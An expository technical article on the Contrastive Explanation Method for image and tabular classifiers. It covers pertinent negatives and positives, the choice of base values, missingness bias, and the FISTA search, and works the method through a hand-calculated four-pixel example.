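# Explaining classifier decisions by missing input features: the Contrastive Explanation Method and contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation

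## Explaining a decision by features that are absent

A program that reads handwritten digits may label an image as a 3 partly because a particular stroke is absent. If a short horizontal stroke is added at the top of the figure, the same program labels it a 5. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) reported this case in *Explanations based on the Missing*, using a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They argued that an explanation of the "3" is incomplete if it lists only the ink on the page, because the absence of the stroke is critical to the classification.

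A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers called features. In a digit image, each feature is the brightness of one pixel. In a medical record, a feature might be a symptom, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

Doctors often explain a diagnosis by the symptoms a patient lacks. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, most likely has flu. The three symptoms would also fit pneumonia, so the diagnosis depends on the absence of sputum and chills. Doctors call such a finding a pertinent negative, and Dhurandhar and colleagues adopted the term for their Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM).

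Most methods for explaining neural networks don't account for absent features, such as a missing stroke. An attribution method gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that such methods, by construction, highlight only what the input contains.

### Why this class rather than that one

A 3 lacks the stroke that would make it a 5 and the closed loops of an 8, but it also lacks wheels, a tail and endless other features that are not worth mentioning. The usual way to pick out the relevant absences is to compare the 3 with a specific alternative. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton observed that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and that the right answer depends on the "that", which he calls the foil. A drought may explain why India has a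 famine this year rather than in other years, but it does not explain why India has a famine when another country with the same drought does not. A better explanation of that difference may be that the Indian government failed to store enough food.

Lipton proposes that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires a cause of the first that has no counterpart for the second. Suppose Monash University invited the philosopher David Lewis in 1979 and Oxford did not. The invitation then explains why Lewis went to Monash rather than to Oxford. Cambridge did not invite him either, but that absence does not help explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton admits that the account needs a principled way to pick out the relevant absence, and leaves the problem open. One can read CEM as an answer for classifiers, where the relevant absence is the smallest set of missing features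 that would change the predicted class if added.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought the idea to AI researchers with an imaginary program that sorts arthropods by their body parts. The program classifies the animal in a picture as a beetle rather than a spider because it has six legs, and a spider has eight. The explanation need not mention the eyes or wings. If the foil is a bee instead, the number of legs doesn't help, because bees also have six, but the missing stinger distinguishes the two in Miller's table of body parts. Changing the foil can therefore move the explanation from a feature that is present to one that is absent.

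Miller also holds that people who ask why always have a foil in mind, even when they leave it unsaid. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think some plain questions come from curiosity and have no foil. This disagreement matters little for a classifier, because the other classes form a finite list and any of them can serve as the foil. It matters more whether the person asking or the procedure chooses the foil.

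A neural network's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The ratio between two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, and a class whose logit is one point higher is about 2.7 times as probable. Explaining why the network chose A rather than B therefore means explaining why A's logit is higher than B's.

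### Pertinent negatives and pertinent positives

A pertinent negative (PN) is a smallest addition to the input that would change the predicted class, and so must stay absent for the prediction to hold. A pertinent positive (PP) is a smallest part of the input that is enough to keep the predicted class. The search can only add to the input to find a PN and only remove from it to find a PP. Together, the PN and PP give an explanation of the form "the input belongs to this class because these features are present and those features are absent."

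Cough, cold and fever are enough for a diagnosis of "flu" as long as all other symptoms are absent, but they no longer guarantee it once the patient starts bringing up sputum. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter notion from logic, the sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that fixes the class whatever the values of the remaining features. A PP doesn't guarantee this, and a PN gives one example of added features that would change the class.

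A PN lists only some of what is missing. Because the addition has to be small, it tends to lead to the nearest class, and the user does not have to name a foil. Dhurandhar and colleagues saw this when they applied CEM to a classifier that rates the fraud risk of invoices. One medium-risk invoice could in principle have moved to low or high risk. High risk was closer, so the PN was an event that would have pushed the invoice there. They expect PNs to be most useful when classes are close together, such as flu and pneumonia. For classes as different as microwaves and airplanes, there are so many possible PNs that they would probably overwhelm the reader.

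The documentation of Alibi, a software library from Seldon, correctly defines pertinent negatives as features that should be "minimally and necessarily absent". Some guides reverse this. The Alan Turing Institute's reference page *Contrastive Explanation Method* defines them as "minimal features that could be removed to change the prediction", and its loan example repeats the mistake. For an applicant who was refused a loan, the page labels the recent late payments a pertinent negative and an extra £5,000 of income a pertinent positive. The late payments are already on the applicant's record, so they are the pertinent positive if they are enough on their own to produce the refusal. The extra £5,000 is the pertinent negative, because the application lacks it and adding it would turn the refusal into an approval.

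A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, close to the original, that the classifier puts in another class. The change can remove features as well as add them, so a counterfactual suits someone who wants to know what could be removed.

### What a pertinent negative is not

The table compares a PN with three other kinds of evidence that are easily confused with it. LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, and CLRP is its contrastive variant.

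| Evidence | Does the input contain it? | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| An addition that would change the class (the PN) | No | CEM |
| A feature that counts against the class | Yes | Negative scores in LRP |
| A feature that favours the class over a rival | Yes | CLRP |
| A concept whose absence raises the activity of a unit inside the network | No | Work on "encoded absence" from 2026 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a class's logit back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it, called the pixel's relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They read a positive share as evidence for the class and a negative share as evidence against it.

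A handwritten 4 from the CEM experiments shows how negative relevance differs from a pertinent negative (PN). LRP gave negative relevance to a small curve at the upper left of the digit. This curve is present in the image and counts slightly against classifying it as a 4, so erasing it should make the classifier more confident. CEM returned a horizontal line that was absent from the image and would have changed the classification to 9 if added.

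Dhurandhar and colleagues also believe that someone who asks why the image is a 4 wants reasons in favour, such as a PN, rather than reasons against, such as a negatively relevant feature. This seems doubtful as a general rule, since a person checking a classifier for faults may care most about the reasons against. Even if the belief is wrong, the two kinds of feature still differ in whether the ink is present in the image.

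In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) designed CLRP to make LRP's maps differ between classes, not to find missing features, as its name might suggest. Given a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, LRP produced almost the same map for "zebra" as for "elephant", highlighting both animals each time. CLRP subtracts a map for "not zebra" from the map for "zebra", which leaves the zebra highlighted.

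Gu and colleagues did not design CLRP to find missing features, and the procedure never adds anything to the image to see whether the class would change. They also acknowledge that CLRP's maps for similar classes still look similar. Pertinent negatives (PNs) should be most useful for similar classes, so CLRP is a poor substitute for CEM on those classes.

More recent work makes CLRP's comparison with one named rival class at a time. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) divide the difference between two classes' logits among visual concepts, which are recurring patterns that an algorithm extracts from the network's activity. They tested this on beagles and English foxhounds, which their network often confuses. Several of the important concepts were evidence for hounds or dogs in general, so they raised both logits and partly cancelled out. One of the ten concepts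 extracted for the beagle class favoured the foxhound.

When the beagle was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with it less often, more of the same concepts raised the beagle's logit while barely raising the ridgeback's or slightly lowering it. Visser and colleagues can thus distinguish evidence shared by both classes, evidence that moves only one logit, and evidence that raises one logit while lowering the other, but all of it is evidence present in the photograph.

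An explanation that mentions absent features does not necessarily identify a pertinent negative (PN). *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid, 2025) generates explanations in nearly the form that CEM uses: the image is a teapot instead of a vase because it contains certain concepts and does not contain certain others. To find the absent concepts, the method compares the teapot with the most similar vase in the test images and lists the concepts it detects only in the vase. It does not check that adding them would make the classifier label the teapot a vase, as CEM requires for a PN.

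Hesse and colleagues use "encoded absence" for cases where the presence of a concept would lower the activity of a unit inside the network. For example, the output for "Irish setter" is higher when the snout of another breed is missing. The predicted class does not have to change. Conversely, a PN can change the predicted class by raising another class's logit, without any encoded absence in the output for the original class.

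### A classifier with four pixels

A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes it possible to compare the methods on equal terms. Its input is four pixels, x₁ to x₄, each with a value from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). It has three classes, and their logits are plain weighted sums:

- A = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃
- B = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃
- C = x₁ + 3x₄

The input to explain is (1, 1, 0, 0), with the first two pixels on and the other two off. A scores 3 + 2 = 5, B scores 3 + 1 = 4 and C scores 1, so the classifier predicts A. Softmax gives A a probability of about 72%, B 27% and C 1%.

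For a weighted sum, the simplest attribution multiplies each pixel's value by its weight, and Bach and colleagues use this rule in their linear example. Applied to A, it gives the four pixels 3, 2, 0 and 0. These numbers add up to the logit, as they should. But both dark pixels get zero whatever their weights, because their values are zero, so the attribution does not distinguish x₃ from x₄.

Either dark pixel could matter. Turning on x₄ adds 3 to C, the most that either pixel can add to a rival class. Turning on x₃ adds only 2 to B, but it also takes 2 away from A. To explain the decision, we need to know which pixel must stay off for the answer to remain A, and how far that pixel could come on before the answer changed.

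## Choosing the value that counts as absent

Calling x₃ and x₄ "off" assumed that a brightness of 0 means nothing is there. CEM requires an assumption like this because a pertinent negative is an addition, and an addition has to start from something. The value that means "nothing there" is called the feature's base value. Moving a feature away from its base value counts as adding something, and moving it towards the base value counts as removing something.

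The explanation of the four-pixel decision depends on the base value. If the base value is 0, the search can brighten x₃ and x₄ but cannot add to x₁ and x₂, which are already fully on. If it is 1, as for dark ink on white paper, the bright pixels x₁ and x₂ count as empty and the dark pixels x₃ and x₄ count as ink. The search can then only darken x₁ and x₂, and no amount of darkening makes B or C overtake A, so there is no pertinent negative. If the base value is 0.5, every pixel is already as far from it as possible, so the search cannot add anything.

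### Base values for images and tables

For digit images, Dhurandhar and colleagues used black (a pixel value of zero) as "no signal". For colour images, they suggested using the most prominent pixel value, such as the median or mode (the most common value) of all the pixels, so that any change from it adds signal. They ran no experiments on colour images.

Tabular data needs more care because zero means different things in different columns. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) gave each column its own base value in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*. Their version of the method, MACEM, only needs to query a classifier for its class probabilities. They prefer that the user supply the base values, but if there are too many columns or the user lacks the expertise, MACEM uses the median for numerical columns and the mode for categorical ones.

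The median has an advantage over the mean when most entries are zero. If five applicants have 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 late payments, the median is 0 and the mean is 2. Zero is the sensible base value here, because with a base value of 2, having no late payments would count as a departure from normal.

MACEM requires every feature of a pertinent negative to be at least as far from its base value as it was in the original input, and every feature of a pertinent positive to be no farther. Because this rule ignores direction, it can produce odd results. Suppose the base value for income is the median, £30,000, and a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £25,000. The applicant would probably like to know whether £30,000 would have been enough. But raising the income to £30,000 moves it onto the base value, so the change counts as a removal and cannot be part of a pertinent negative. A change to £20,000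 or £36,000 could be, because both are farther from the median than £25,000 is. With a base value of 0, any rise in income would count as an addition.

"Adding" a feature can therefore mean lowering its value. For one refused loan in a German credit data set, MACEM's pertinent negative included more money in the checking account, but also a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

### Turning categories into numbers

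Categories such as "renter" and "homeowner" have no natural order, so there is no obvious sense in which one is farther from the base value than another. MACEM orders them by how often they occur. If a category occurs c times in the data and the commonest one occurs c_max times, the category gets the number

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

The commonest category always gets 0, which makes it the base value, and a category that occurs only once gets 1. In the paper's example, a column has three categories with counts of 11, 6 and 1:

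| Category | Count | Calculation | r | Search values that round to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | (11 − 11) / 10 | 0 | Below 0.25 |
| B | 6 | (11 − 6) / 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| C | 1 | (11 − 1) / 10 | 1 | Above 0.75 |

The search moves along the scale from 0 to 1 as if the column were numerical. Before each query to the classifier, MACEM rounds the current value to the nearest category, because the classifier accepts only actual categories.

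Dividing by c_max − 1 rather than by the gap between the largest and smallest counts gives categories with similar counts similar values. With counts of 100, 98 and 97, the formula gives 0, 0.02 and 0.03. Dividing by the gap would give 0, 0.67 and 1, making three almost equally common categories look very different. However, two categories with the same count get the same value, so rounding cannot distinguish them. If every entry in the column is unique, c_max is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

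The mapping assumes that rare values are informative. In the 2019 paper, Dhurandhar and colleagues defend this with an example from health records. Most people do not have cancer, so a cancer diagnosis stands out and may call for action. The same rule misleads on records from a cancer clinic, where most patients have cancer. "Cancer" becomes the base value and "no cancer" becomes the feature that someone can add, so an explanation could describe a healthy patient as having something extra. Rarity also depends on how people filled in the form, so a rarely used code for "not recorded" would rank as highly informative.

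Special codes also cause problems in numerical columns. A data set from the credit-scoring company FICO uses −7, −8 and −9 as codes rather than measurements, and the MACEM experiments replaced them with 0 by hand. This is safe only in columns where 0 is a neutral value. In a column that counts the months since the last missed payment, for example, 0 would mean a payment missed this month.

### Zero is not always black

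Programmers often rescale pixels before training a network, which changes the number that stands for black. The main text of the CEM paper describes black as zero, but its supplement gives the pixels a range from −0.5 to 0.5. On that scale, black is −0.5 and zero is mid-grey. The supplement also limits the perturbation variable δ, the vector of changes that the search optimises, to values from 0 to 0.5. Read literally, this lets the search brighten a black pixel only to mid-grey. For pertinent positives, the classifier receives δ alone, so the part of the digit that the search keeps would sit on a grey background instead of a black one.

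Later software handles this in different ways. *CEM MNIST.ipynb*, a notebook for IBM's explanation library AIX360, sets an offset of 0.5. The program adds the offset to every pixel before the search, so that black is zero again, and subtracts it before passing the image to the classifier.

Alibi's no_info_val setting specifies the value that counts as absent. In Seldon's *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to MNIST*, pixels range from −0.5 to 0.5 and no_info_val is −1. Although −1 is darker than any real pixel, it works as well as −0.5 would, because brightening a pixel moves it away from both values. With this setting, the search found a pertinent negative that changed the prediction from 5 to 3.

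In Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem*, the search for a pertinent negative resets any pixel that is not farther from no_info_val than it was in the original image. If no_info_val were 0, the program would undo every change to a black pixel, because black (-0.5) and white (0.5) are equally far from 0 and every shade between them is closer. A dark grey pixel at the edge of a stroke could still get darker, so the program would report a thinner stroke as an addition.

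Setting no_info_val does not fully solve the problem for pertinent positives. For these, the program subtracts the altered image from the original and gives the difference to the classifier. Where the two images agree, the difference is 0, which is mid-grey on this scale regardless of no_info_val. Scaling pixels from 0 to 1 avoids the problem.

If the user sets no value, the program stops with an error. It can also take the median or mean of each feature from training data, but *CEM*, Seldon's documentation page for the method, describes this as naive and recommends using domain knowledge instead. The median can fail even on digits. If more than half of the training images have ink at some pixel near the centre, the median there is not black, so the dark hole in a 0 counts as a present feature.

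### Black pixels and light backgrounds in photographs

Rescaling does not help when black is part of the subject. Hesse and colleagues object that black pixels in natural images can carry meaning, as in a dog's nose or a zebra's dark stripes. If a classifier's answer depends on a black region, a method that equates black with absence cannot distinguish a response to something black from a response to something missing.

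Light backgrounds cause a different problem, which Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*. Suppose a photograph shows a dark mole with brightness 0.2 on pale skin with brightness 0.8. If adding means raising pixel values, the search can raise the mole's pixels by 0.6, which erases the mole but counts as an addition.

Using the most common pixel value as the base, here 0.8, solves this case, because brightening the mole then counts as a removal, as it should. But the rule depends on the background filling most of the picture. In a close-up where the mole fills the frame, the most common value belongs to the mole, and the skin around it is treated as the signal. A beach scene with sand, sea and sky has no single background colour. This is why Luss and colleagues stopped using pixel values and redefined addition in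 terms of recognisable attributes.

### What the classifier does with a blank input

A base value should also be neutral for the classifier, so that an input with every feature at its base value favours no class. Black is neutral for the four-pixel classifier, because an all-black input gives three logits of 0 and a probability of one third for each class. An all-white input gives logits of 3, 6 and 4, and the classifier assigns it to B with a probability of 84%.

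In the 2019 paper, Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that explanation methods for images usually treat a blank image as containing no information, although a classifier may confidently assign it to a class. This matters most for pertinent positives, the smallest parts of an input that are enough to keep its class. If the classifier already assigns a blank image to that class, the pertinent positive is empty.

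The log in *CEM MNIST.ipynb* can be used to test whether black is neutral for this network, because the search for a pertinent positive starts from an empty image. The notebook explains an image of a 3, for which the logit is 19.4 for "3" and 14.4 for the runner-up, "5", making "3" about 140 times as probable as "5". On the empty image, the logit for "3" is −0.1 and the highest logit for any other digit is 1.0, making that digit about three times as probable as "3". Black is therefore not perfectly neutral, but it is close enough that a pertinent positive for "3" has to contain some non-black pixels.

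Attribution methods require the same choice, and the chosen value is usually called the "baseline". Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that many of these methods leave the baseline unspecified, which they compare to giving a car's speed without saying what it is relative to. Integrated gradients has an explicit baseline. It averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along a straight path from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input.

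For a weighted sum, the steepness is the weight, so each pixel gets its weight times its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the four pixels get 3, 2, 0 and 0 for class A, as before. With a white baseline, they get 0, 0, 2 and 0. x₃ now gets all the credit for being dark, because turning it on would lower A's logit by 2. An attribution method can therefore credit an absent feature if the baseline contains it. However, x₁ and x₂ get nothing, even though they supply A's whole logit of 5. The white-baseline scores add up to 2, so they explain the difference between A's logit on the input and on an all-white image, rather than the logit of 5.

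Cui and Fan tested the object detector DETR on completely black images and found that it produced boxes and class scores. Even so, they propose fixing the input baseline at all zeros, recording the model's output for it, and explaining the change from that output. Recording the blank output is good practice for CEM too. Their case for zero is weaker. They argue that people and models both read images through pixel values, which implicitly start at 0. But many photograph classifiers first subtract the average colour from their inputs, so an input of zeros to those networks is a flat patch of average colour.

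### Bias caused by masking

A base value that looks neutral on a blank image can still distort the result when it covers only part of a picture. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a network that detects tumours in brain scans. The network correctly classified a clean scan as "tumour", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. Brain scans already contain black areas, so a colour can distort the result even if it occurs naturally in the background.

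The authors call this error missingness bias because it has a consistent direction. They measure it by comparing the share of images that the network puts in each class before and after masking random features. If p is a class's share on clean images and q is its share on masked ones, the bias is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over the classes. It is 0 when masking leaves the shares unchanged. If a network classifies half of the clean scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

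Replacing black with the average pixel value gave inconsistent results. An explicit marker for missing data was not reliably better. XGBoost, which builds decision trees and accepts missing entries, became more biased on two medical data sets when features were marked as missing. A small linear correction to the logits, fitted on pairs of clean and masked inputs, worked well. Sridhar and colleagues tried it with two attribution methods that rely on masking, but not with CEM. The resulting explanation describes the corrected classifier, which may differ from the one in use.

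The bias tends to grow with the share of features masked. It probably affects pertinent positives more than pertinent negatives, because finding a pertinent positive involves removing most of the input, while a pertinent negative leaves most of it unchanged.

### A procedure for choosing and testing a base value

1. Find out what numbers the classifier receives after all rescaling, and locate "nothing there" on that scale. For digits it may be 0, −0.5 or something else.
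2. Ask someone who knows the data for a base value for each feature. Use the median or the mode only where nobody can give one, and deal with special codes separately.
3. Move a few features away from their base values by hand and look at the result. If a stroke gets thinner or an object fades, the base value is wrong.
4. Give the classifier an input with every feature at its base value and record the probabilities. If one class is far ahead, try another base value, or report the blank result next to every explanation for that class.
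5. Set random features to their base values in a few hundred inputs, starting with a tenth of the features and working up to most of them. Compare the share of each class with its share on the untouched inputs. A steady drift towards one class is missingness bias.
6. If two base values pass these tests, run the explanation with both. A feature that appears with only one of them depends on the choice of base value as well as on the classifier.

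## Running the Contrastive Explanation Method

With black as the base value, there is an exact answer to which dark pixel must stay off in the four-pixel case. CEM looks for it by minimisation. It gives every possible addition a penalty, which is high if the addition fails to change the class and also rises with the addition's size, and searches for the addition with the smallest penalty.

### The cost of an addition

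Let x be the input and t the class that the classifier predicts for it. The search varies δ, the vector of changes, and the classifier receives x + δ. Dhurandhar and colleagues minimise

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

over every δ that only adds to the input. With a base value of 0 and pixels between 0 and 1, no entry of δ can be negative and no pixel of x + δ can exceed 1.

The first term measures how far the classifier is from changing its answer:

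f(δ) = max{score of t − highest score of any other class, −κ}

The scores are the classifier's outputs for x + δ, either logits or probabilities. The rival is whichever class other than t has the highest score at that point in the search. While t is ahead, f equals its lead over the rival, so the search can reduce f by raising the rival's score or lowering t's. Once the rival is ahead by κ, f stays at −κ even if the gap widens. A function that slopes down and then goes flat like this is called a hinge loss.

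The margin κ sets how far the rival class's score must exceed the original class's score. At κ = 0 a tie is enough, which leaves the changed input on the boundary between the two classes. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) showed that such inputs can be fragile. They altered digit images to fool one network, then gave the same images to a second network that had extra training to resist such attacks. Few of the images made with κ = 0 fooled the second network, but nearly 99% of those made with κ = 50 did. A pertinent negative found with κ = 0 may likewise no longer change the predicted class if someone retrains the classifier.

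The next two terms form the elastic net. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of their squares. At β = 0.1, turning one pixel fully on adds a penalty of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Spreading the same brightness evenly over four pixels adds 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, because squaring shrinks small changes. The absolute values limit this spreading. Their penalty grows at the same rate from the first bit of brightness, so a pixel stays at exactly 0 unless brightening it does enough to change the class.

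A higher β gives fewer but stronger changes. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.01 on images of digits, the average sum of absolute changes fell from 22.6 to 13.6, while the largest change to any one pixel rose from 0.51 to 0.85.

The last term uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress typical inputs and rebuild them. AE(x + δ) is the rebuilt version of the changed input. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds a normal digit well and a digit covered in specks badly, so the rebuilding error penalises unrealistic changes. At γ = 100, a squared error of 0.011 adds as much to the objective as turning one pixel fully on.

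Dhurandhar and colleagues included this term only when they had an accurate autoencoder. They left it out for brain scans because they had fewer than 300, and for invoices because any combination of features seemed reasonable.

### The answer for four pixels

The classifier's logits are A = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃, B = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ and C = x₁ + 3x₄, and the input is (1, 1, 0, 0). Only pixels 3 and 4 can get brighter. Brightening pixel 4 raises only C, which reaches 4 at full brightness, still below A's 5. Each unit of brightness added to pixel 3 lowers A by 2 and raises B by 2, so A's lead of 1 over B shrinks by 4 per unit. Brightening pixel 3 by δ₃ = 0.25 therefore ties A and B at 4.5.

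Whether CEM reaches that point depends on c. With κ = 0 and pixel 4 off, the cost up to the tie is

c(1 − 4δ₃) + βδ₃ + δ₃²

Its slope is −4c + β + 2δ₃, which is zero at δ₃ = (4c − β)/2. For c = 0.1 and β = 0.1 this gives 0.15. A still leads there by 4.7 to 4.3, so the search fails, because brightening the pixel further would increase the penalty by more than it would reduce the classification loss.

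For c = 1 the formula gives 1.95, but this is past the tie at 0.25, where the formula no longer applies. From 0.25 onwards the hinge is flat and extra brightness only adds to the penalties, so the minimum is at 0.25. Any c of 0.15 or more gives the same result. If κ is 0.2, the minimum moves to 0.3, where B leads 4.6 to 4.4.

Pixel 3 is therefore the pertinent negative. Pixel 4 stays at 0 because C is not the runner-up, so brightening it increases the penalty without changing f. CEM thus distinguishes the two dark pixels, which both scored zero when each pixel was multiplied by its weight.

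### How the solver works

A neural network's logits are too complicated for this kind of algebra, so Dhurandhar and colleagues use projected FISTA, short for "fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm". It starts with δ = 0 and repeats four steps:

1. **Gradient step.** Compute the slope of the cost for each pixel, leaving out the β term. Move each pixel against its slope by the step size α times the slope.
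2. **Shrinkage.** Move every value towards 0 by a fixed amount, and set any value closer to 0 than that amount to exactly 0. This step handles the β term, which has no single slope at 0.
3. **Projection.** Move any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. A negative change becomes 0, which enforces the rule that δ may only add.
4. **Momentum.** Begin the next gradient step a little further along, by adding k/(k + 3) of the latest change in δ and projecting again. Here k is 0 on the first pass, 1 on the second and so on.

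This example runs the four-pixel case with c = 1, β = 0.1, κ = 0 and a constant step size α = 0.01. The slope for pixel 3 is −4, so the gradient step raises its change to 0.04, and shrinkage by α × β = 0.001 reduces it to 0.039. The slope for pixel 2 is +1, because brightening it helps A more than B. The gradient step lowers its change to −0.01, shrinkage brings it to −0.009, and projection resets it to 0. Pixels 1 and 4 don't affect A's lead over B, so their changes stay at 0.

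The next five passes take pixel 3 to 0.077, 0.124, 0.179, 0.241 and 0.270. Only the last value is past the tie, so it is the first success. The hinge is flat there, so the penalties start to pull the pixel back towards 0.25.

Chen and colleagues compared this kind of solver with an ordinary optimiser that has no shrinkage step. With the ordinary optimiser, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average sum of absolute changes only from 22.5 to 22.3, compared with the much larger fall described above for the solver with shrinkage.

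### Two discrepancies in the printed update

Shrinking by α × β, as in the example above, is the standard rule and leads to the minimum of the stated objective. The update that Dhurandhar and colleagues print shrinks by β alone, as do the attack by Chen and colleagues and the code in Seldon's Alibi library. With a step size α of 0.01, this makes the penalty on absolute changes a hundred times heavier, as if β were 10 instead of 0.1.

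A four-pixel example shows the difference. If each pass shrinks pixel 3 by 0.1, the pixel stays at 0 unless c exceeds 2.5, so searches with c = 0.1 and c = 1 both return nothing. With c = 10, the first three values are 0.3, 0.194 and 0.464, which alternate between the two sides of the tie.

A program that works this way can still find a valid pertinent negative, because it checks the predicted class after every step. But the result may not be the smallest one, and the same β can produce very different amounts of shrinkage in different programs. A new implementation should shrink by α × β, and copying a published β may not reproduce the published results.

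The other discrepancy looks like a slip. The printed formula for the part of the objective used in the gradient step omits c, which would make the search over c pointless. The earlier attack and Seldon's code both include c.

### Searching over c

The value of c that will work for a given input isn't known in advance, so the program runs the solver several times. Dhurandhar and colleagues start at c = 0.1 and run nine searches of 1,000 steps each. If a search never changes the class, the program multiplies c by 10 for the next one. After a success, it lowers c to test whether a smaller addition is enough. The paper describes this adjustment only as averaging. Seldon's code takes the midpoint between the highest c that failed and the lowest that succeeded.

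If each search reaches the minimum of its cost, and a tie counts as a success, the nine searches for the four-pixel case go like this:

| Search | c | Pixel 3 | Class changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.213 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.156 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.128 | 0.206 | No |
| 8 | 0.142 | 0.234 | No |
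| 9 | 0.149 | 0.248 | No |

The searches converge on 0.15, the smallest c that works. In this example, every c that works gives the same answer, so lowering c doesn't improve it. In a real network, a lower c can help because a high c makes the solver take large steps that overshoot the boundary.

Dhurandhar and colleagues count a δ as successful when f is 0, so a tie between classes counts as a success at κ = 0. Seldon's code resolves a tie in favor of the class listed first. With the order A, B, C, it would reject 0.25 and accept only a slightly brighter value.

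The test also needs care when κ is above 0, because the printed f then falls below 0 when the rival class scores higher than t. Seldon uses max{0, lead of t + κ}, which is 0 exactly when the rival leads by at least κ. The two versions differ only by the constant κ, so they reach their minimum at the same points.

The program returns the successful δ with the smallest elastic-net penalty across all the searches. This final choice ignores the autoencoder's error, so the program can choose a small but odd-looking addition over a slightly larger and more realistic one. A smaller successful addition may also exist, because the objective can have many local minima and the solver is not guaranteed to find the lowest.

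### Settings in the paper and in Alibi

The current defaults are in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.cem*, the library's reference page for the method. Seldon's guide uses somewhat different values for its digit example.

| Setting | Dhurandhar and colleagues, digits | Seldon, defaults | Seldon, digit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| γ | 0 or 100 | 0 | 100 |
| First c | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
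| Searches over c | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Steps per search | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First step size | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Scores in f | Logits | Probabilities | Probabilities |

According to Seldon's guide, the paper uses a κ of 0. Both programs shrink the step size as a search goes on.

When a classifier is very confident, using probabilities instead of logits gives the class term much less influence on the search, because a change in the logits hardly changes the probabilities. If one class leads another by five logit points, as in the digit 3 discussed earlier, the lead in probability changes only about a seventy-fifth as fast as the lead in logits. This weaker influence may be why Seldon starts with a larger c.

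The switch also changes what κ means. In the four-pixel case, a κ of 0.2 puts pixel 3 at 0.3 when the margin is measured in logits, but at about 0.35 when it is measured in probabilities. Probabilities can't satisfy a κ of 1 or more, so the program would never report a success.

Some of Alibi's other defaults can catch users out:

- The allowed range for each feature runs from minus ten billion to ten billion. For images, the user should set it to the real range of pixel values, or the search may return pixels brighter than white.
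- The program keeps the first explainer's settings for the rest of the session, even if the user creates a new explainer. Someone who tries β = 0.1 and then β = 1 could get the same result twice and wrongly conclude that β makes no difference. Seldon advises clearing the TensorFlow session first and then reloading the model if necessary.
- If no search succeeds, the program gives a warning and returns no explanation. There may really be no pertinent negative, or c may have been too low. Running more searches over c helps to tell which.

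Alibi can also explain a classifier that it can only query. It estimates each slope by slightly raising and then lowering one feature, so a single gradient for a 784-pixel digit takes 1,568 predictions. The user can reduce the number of predictions by having Alibi estimate the gradient less often, for instance every hundred steps. In Seldon's code, however, the penalties keep pulling δ back towards 0 during the other 99 steps, while the class term does nothing to counteract them.

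Seldon's guide recommends testing how robust the default weights are for each new application. The shrinkage rule is another reason to test them, because the effective penalty depends on both the step size and β.

### What changes if the search may also delete

If the four-pixel search could also darken pixels, as a counterfactual search can, the change with the smallest sum of squares that ties A with B would dim pixel 2 by 1/17 and brighten pixel 3 by 4/17, or about 0.24. Its sum of squares is 0.059, slightly below the 0.0625 for brightening pixel 3 alone. The answer would then combine something absent with something present, because it depends partly on pixel 2 being on.

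The elastic net discourages this mixture. At β = 0.1, the best change dims pixel 2 by only about 0.024. When β is above 1/6, the best change does not alter pixel 2, even though deletion is allowed.

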